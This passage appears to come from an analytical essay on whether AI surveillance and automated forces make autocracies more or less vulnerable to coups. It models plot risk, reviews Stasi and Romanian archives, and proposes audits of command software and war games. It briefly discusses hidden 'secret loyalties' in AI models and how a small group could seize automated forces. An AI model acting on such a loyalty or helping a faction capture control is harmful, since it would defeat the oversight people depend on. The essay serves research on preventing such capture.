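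To have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in annual risk from 1 to 0.5 percent, a study would need about 4,700 country-years with AI monitoring and as many without it. With only five countries, collecting either sample would take more than 900 years.

Including other autocracies adds cases, but not enough. The survival analysis by Frantz and colleagues contains 41 regime collapses in roughly 1,100 country-years. They report that coups caused about 9 percent of the falls of dictatorships between 2001 and 2017, or around four cases, down from about a third between 1946 and 2000. Four cases are too few to show whether digital repression affects coups, and the decline began with changes that had little to do with AI.

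Counting failed coup attempts as well as successful ones gives researchers more cases. Mehrl and Escribà-Folch found a yearly attempt rate of 6.2 percent, and at that rate about 720 country-years in each group would be enough to detect a halving. But most of those attempts took place in military regimes and weak states, where plotters do not have to get past party committees and political commissars. A large sample would therefore be less informative about single-party autocracies, even though it would improve knowledge of coups in general.

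Surveillance could also change which plots enter the data. If the police arrest generals for plotting, the government may conceal the plot, call it corruption or announce that it has foiled a coup. Better detection could therefore lower the number of recorded attempts by stopping plots before outsiders notice them, even if officials plotted as much as before. A government that publicised every such arrest as a foiled coup would raise the number.

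The systems in these studies help people find, silence or mislead other people, but human police still make the arrests. The studies offer some indirect evidence about monitoring. Because none of them covers automated force, they offer no evidence about whether a faction could seize a state by taking control of its machines.

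## Observations that would separate the two arguments

Because coups in party states are so rare, researchers will probably learn more by splitting the risk into parts and looking for evidence about each one. For a faction to capture the state, a plot has to begin, stay hidden until the plotters are ready, and then succeed. So

yearly risk of capture = *b* × *h* × *s*,

where *b* is the chance that a plot begins in a given year, *h* is the chance that it stays hidden until launch, and *s* is the chance that it then succeeds. The table uses invented values to give one case in which AI lowers the risk and one in which AI raises it.

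| | Without AI | AI protects the ruler | AI helps plotters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plot begins (*b*) | 10% | 4% | 4% |
| It stays hidden (*h*) | 20% | 5% | 40% |
| It then succeeds (*s*) | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Yearly chance of an attempt (*b* × *h*) | 2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Yearly risk of capture | 1% | 0.12% | 1.28% |

In both AI columns, fear of surveillance prevents more than half of the plots that would otherwise begin, and automation helps any plotters who do act. The ruler is about eight times safer in one column, but somewhat less safe in the last, even though attempts become rarer there. A historian who counted attempts in that case would wrongly conclude that surveillance had made him safer.

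Halving any one factor halves the risk, so the factor that matters most is the one AI can change most. If half of all coups already succeed, a higher success rate can at most double the risk. Secrecy can affect the risk much more. The difference in secrecy makes the risk eight times as high in the last column as in the protective one, while the difference in success rates raises it by only another third.

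The number of people a plot needs could explain that whole difference in secrecy. If each approach carries a 20 percent risk of exposure, a plot that needs 13 approaches stays hidden about 5 percent of the time, compared with about 41 percent for one that needs 4. With the other values in the last column, AI makes the ruler less safe if plotters need 5 approaches or fewer, and safer if they need 6 or more.

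The factors also affect each other. Someone deciding whether to start a plot cares about *h* × *s*, which is 10 percent without AI, 3 percent where AI protects the ruler and 32 percent where it helps plotters. If exposure is as bad for the plotter as defeat, the prize must be worth about 9, 32 or 2 times the possible loss, respectively, to justify starting. Using the same *b* in both AI columns therefore probably understates the difference between them.

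### What the winner gains

The expression leaves out how much a successful faction gains. Suppose a faction that takes power without AI keeps it for 10 years on average, while one with automated forces keeps it for 100. Without AI, each year brings an expected 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 years of rule by a usurper. With the figures in the protective column, each year brings 0.0012 × 100 = 0.12 years. The country could then expect to spend slightly more time under a usurper than it would without AI, even though the ruler would be about eight times safer.

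Forethought adds that if the coup happened in the country that led the world in AI, the winner might eventually dominate other countries too. Foreigners would then have a large stake in the risk of a coup, even if the ruler considered that risk small.

### Where the predictions differ

Several of the changes that outsiders can observe most easily fit both arguments.

| Observation | If AI makes rulers coup-proof | If AI makes capture easier | Separates the arguments? |
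|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of attempts | Few | Possibly few, but each more dangerous | No, both predict few |
| Purges | More, because the ruler can remove officials safely | More, because those who run the monitoring can turn it on rivals | No, both predict more |
| Personalization | More | More, until a faction takes over | No, both predict more |
| Size of plots | Still dozens of people | A handful | Yes |
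| Leaders of plots | Generals and party rivals, as before | Security chiefs and system controllers | Yes |
| Success rate | About half, or lower | Higher | Weakly |
| Speed | A day or more, while officers choose sides | Hours | Yes, but only after a coup |
| Plots found before they start | Most, including small ones | Mostly large ones | Yes, if outsiders learn of them |

Martínez Pérez's finding that power became more personal after regimes adopted AI surveillance supports neither argument. The success rate of coups is a poor guide, because it could fall if plotters with more to gain acted on worse odds.

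Evidence about who leads plots is more useful, but it has to be compared with plots from before advanced AI, since the KGB chairman organised the Soviet coup of 1991 without it. Existing datasets help only partly. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a global register of coups since 1945, records what type of actor started each one. A category such as "military" would not show that a general had relied on two engineers, so researchers would have to record separately who controlled the communications and software.

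Researchers could also look at what happens to a coup winner's allies. *The Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021) distinguishes coups that replace the leader but keep the ruling coalition from those that substantially change the coalition. If automated force means a winner no longer needs allies, coups that keep the coalition should become less common.

### Monitoring systems introduced in stages

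A party that adopts a new system for monitoring officials will probably introduce it in some provinces before others. Researchers could then compare officials already under the system with those not yet under it, much as Xu did with police surveillance of the public. Provincial officials rarely launch coups, so researchers would need to measure more common behavior, such as how often officials from different agencies meet privately, report each other, or jointly complain about a party secretary.

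The most useful comparison would be between the officials who run the AI monitoring system and other officials. If monitoring strengthens only the ruler, its operators should be investigated about as often as other officials with similar records. If it also gives the operators power of their own, investigations of them and their friends should become rarer after the system is adopted, while investigations of their rivals become more common.

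China's Zero Trust system would have suited this design if the authorities had chosen its 30 locations by lottery instead of mostly picking poor, remote ones. Officials elsewhere may also have become more careful because they expected to be next, which would make the system's effect look smaller than it was. Even a well-run study of this kind could show only whether monitoring makes officials coordinate less. It would provide little evidence about generals with troops and none about automated force.

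### The archives of communist elites

Researchers can use opened secret police archives to study plots that never became coups. East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, left at least 111 kilometres of material, according to Times Higher Education's *How the Stasi archive handles potentially incriminating information*. Some of it is suitable for statistical analysis. In *The Stasi Files*, for example, Piotrowska uses the folders of almost 300 informants to study how the Stasi recruited them and how they responded to incentives.

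But the Stasi watched the public much more freely than it watched the leadership. From the mid-1950s, it needed permission from Walter Ulbricht or, later, Erich Honecker to spy on the party apparatus (Münkel 2015, *Staatssicherheit*). The Stasi did guard the Politburo's residential compound and supply its housekeepers, but it remains unclear whether the housekeepers also reported on the residents.

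This makes East Germany a weak test of what happens when a ruler monitors the whole elite. The ban is still informative because it followed a period when the party had little control over its police. The first security minister, Wilhelm Zaisser, was also the Politburo member responsible for security, so he supervised himself and kept the party largely ignorant of the ministry's operations. He lost his post four weeks after the uprising of June 1953. A present-day party that refused to let its security service use AI to monitor senior officials might have the same fear of capture.

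The archive also omits some of the most important exchanges, because Erich Mielke, who ran the Stasi from 1957, settled the main questions with Ulbricht and then Honecker in private talks that left no written record. The Independent reports that he apparently kept a file on Honecker in a red suitcase in his safe.

In October 1989 Stasi head Erich Mielke sided against East Germany's ruler, Erich Honecker. On the 16th, the day before the Politburo forced Honecker out, Mielke sent his challenger, Egon Krenz, a report warning of growing public anger and possible strikes. Politburo members normally received such reports, but only Krenz and the Stasi's own leaders got this one, according to Stasi-Mediathek, the Stasi archive's online collection. The episode supports the claim that people who run surveillance can help a faction. But Honecker fell because all his Politburo colleagues told him to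 go, not because of a coup, so Krenz may not have needed the help.

Romania provides a better example of an actual plot. In 1984 the retired general Nicolae Militaru and several others planned to overthrow Nicolae Ceaușescu while he was visiting West Germany that October. AESGS's *Nicolae Ceausescu and the Army* recounts that Militaru approached former subordinates and some of them reported him. The former head of military counterintelligence later said that two serving generals had reported him immediately. Other accounts name a third general as an informer.

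A historian could use cases like this to estimate the risk of exposure each time a plotter approaches someone. The account includes seven participants and three possible informers, which would suggest a risk of about 30 percent. The true risk was probably lower, because Ion Iliescu, a participant who later became president, recalled sounding out other people who avoided the subject. Plots in which nobody informed are also less likely to appear in the files, so an estimate based only on exposed plots would be too high.

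The records also contain reports of plots that did not happen. In November 1984 the Stasi reported that Romanian officers had attempted a putsch in 1982 or 1983 and that special forces had "liquidated" many of them. Its source was a Romanian tourist, and AESGS says the information was inaccurate. Western newspapers had carried similar rumours in early 1983, so finding the story in both places would not confirm it.

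Romanian sources are harder to check than East German ones. Almost all of the Stasi archive became public, but the same did not happen with the archive of the Securitate, the Romanian secret police, according to the Wilson Center's *Inside the Securitate Archives*. Nobody has established what happened to the military counterintelligence directorate's files, which would matter most here. Besides surveillance, Ceaușescu protected himself by frequently moving commanders between posts so that none could build up independent power, according to Opris's *A military plot against the president of Romania (october 1984)*.

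Comparing several communist states could help separate these influences. Thomson (2024), in *Chekists and Secret Informants*, compiled figures on their secret police officers and informants. After Stalin died in 1953, elites in East Germany and Romania kept control of the secret police and expanded it. Thomson finds that leaders in Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland lost their posts and control of the security apparatus, and that these transitions led elites to limit its power. However, a united elite may have made a large police force possible, rather than a large police force keeping the elite united.

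Archives can show how people discovered past coup plots, how many people the plots needed, and when the police took sides, but they contain nothing about AI systems that can carry out a coup with hardly any people.

### Audits of who can change command software

An audit could measure more directly how many people a plot needs. Suppose a capital has 400 armed robots. The auditors would list everyone who can sign orders, install updates, change the valid keys or cut the network. They would then find the smallest group that could command enough robots to take the main buildings, or disable enough to let a few soldiers do it. To check the answer, they could ask that group to make a harmless change, such as turning on a light on every robot, and record who noticed and how quickly.

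This check matters because written rules can be misleading. The rules may require four officials to approve an update, but if a contractor's maintenance account can install one without their approval, the smallest group that can do so is one person. An audit can also show whether several forces depend on the same supplier.

Forethought recommends that auditors check for secret loyalties by examining the model, its training data and its training code, and that several independent groups test how the model behaves. Even a careful audit could miss a hidden loyalty, and it cannot show whether the people with access will ever plot.

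Party states are unlikely to let outsiders carry out such an audit. Researchers could examine similar systems elsewhere, such as police drone fleets in democracies, and search procurement notices for shared suppliers. A ruler could order a secret audit, but a plotter who obtained the results would learn whom to recruit, and the auditors would join the small group of people the ruler has to trust.

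### Simulations and war games

War games can test combinations of elite monitoring and automated force that no state has yet tried. The organisers would run four versions, with both, with neither and with each alone. Players could take the parts of a ruler, generals, a security chief and engineers, and each team would receive its own goals and information. The organisers would record how many people the plotters approached, who led them, how long each plot took and whether it succeeded.

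If AI raised the rate of successful capture from 20 to 50 percent, about 40 games of each version would usually be enough to detect the change. The four versions would need about 160 games, which is a lot of work but would take much less time than collecting evidence from real coups. The games might also reveal strategies the designers had not considered, such as a security chief inventing a plot to get emergency access to the machines.

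However, players don't face execution if they lose, so they may take risks that a real general would not. The designers also have to decide how well the software detects plots and how many people it takes to seize control of the robots. If they assume that three people are enough, many successful small plots in the game would be weak evidence about a real state. The games are more useful for finding out which assumptions change the result, and audits could then check those assumptions against real systems.

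### Why a long quiet period would settle little

Suppose a party state automates its forces and 20 years pass without a capture. With the risks in the opening table, the chance of such a quiet period is 98 percent if AI protects the ruler and 77 percent if it helps plotters. Someone who first thought the two cases equally likely should now put the chance that AI protects the ruler at only 56 percent. Reaching 95 percent would take about 250 quiet years.

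Even this overstates what the years without a takeover show, because the risk may not be constant. If the state lacked machines able to seize the capital with few human helpers for the first 18 of the 20 years, those years would be almost no evidence about the danger of a complete takeover, and the estimate would barely move from 50 percent.

Governments learned from failed coups which units to move away from the capital and which officers to watch. But if the first successful attack on an automated system gives the winner control of everything, the old leadership could not correct its mistake, although other countries might learn from it.

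Outside observers might not recognize a capture. A faction that controlled the ruler's briefings and AI systems could leave him in office making speeches while it issued orders in his name, and observers would record those years as stable.

Events more common than coups would be better evidence. Safety engineers study rare accidents partly by counting near misses, and researchers could likewise count stolen keys, unauthorised software changes, arrests of system administrators and orders that machines wrongly accepted. Twenty years without a coup would be much stronger evidence that the regime was secure if there had been no such incidents than if there had been a dozen. But the state would have strong reasons to keep these incidents secret.

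### Foiled plots and invented ones

The share of plots that stay hidden until launch, *h*, has the largest effect of any factor in the opening example, but secrecy makes it especially hard to measure. The Cline Center's register lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies from 1945 to early 2026. If those were all the plots that existed, *h* would be 76 percent. If *h* were 20 percent, as the table assumes, the 880 coups launched would imply about 3,500 foiled plots, more than twelve times as many as the register lists.

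Coup datasets can miss even actual attempts. An earlier update of the Cline Center data added 67 events, 47 of which came from checking another coup dataset. Plots that were never carried out are even easier to miss. In *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2018*, Marshall and Marshall (2019) are confident that their list of successful coups is complete and consider their coverage of failed attempts good, but their coverage of plots more questionable. They separate plots that governments discovered from those that governments merely alleged, because officials often use allegations to justify repression.

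In a hypothetical state, ten real plots begin over 30 years. Monitoring stops eight, and the other two become coup attempts. The government announces three of the stopped plots, describes the other five as corruption cases, and invents three more plots to justify purges. A dataset would then contain two attempts and six plots, three of them invented, and would omit five real plots.

One case from China is hard to classify. In October 2017 Liu Shiyu, then the country's chief securities regulator, accused six fallen leaders, including Bo Xilai and Zhou Yongkang, of plotting to usurp the party's leadership. Courts had already convicted Bo and Zhou of bribery, abuse of power and other crimes, but not of plotting a coup. A researcher who counted Liu's accusation as a foiled plot would conclude that the party's monitoring had stopped a coup, while one who relied on the verdicts would record no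 plot.
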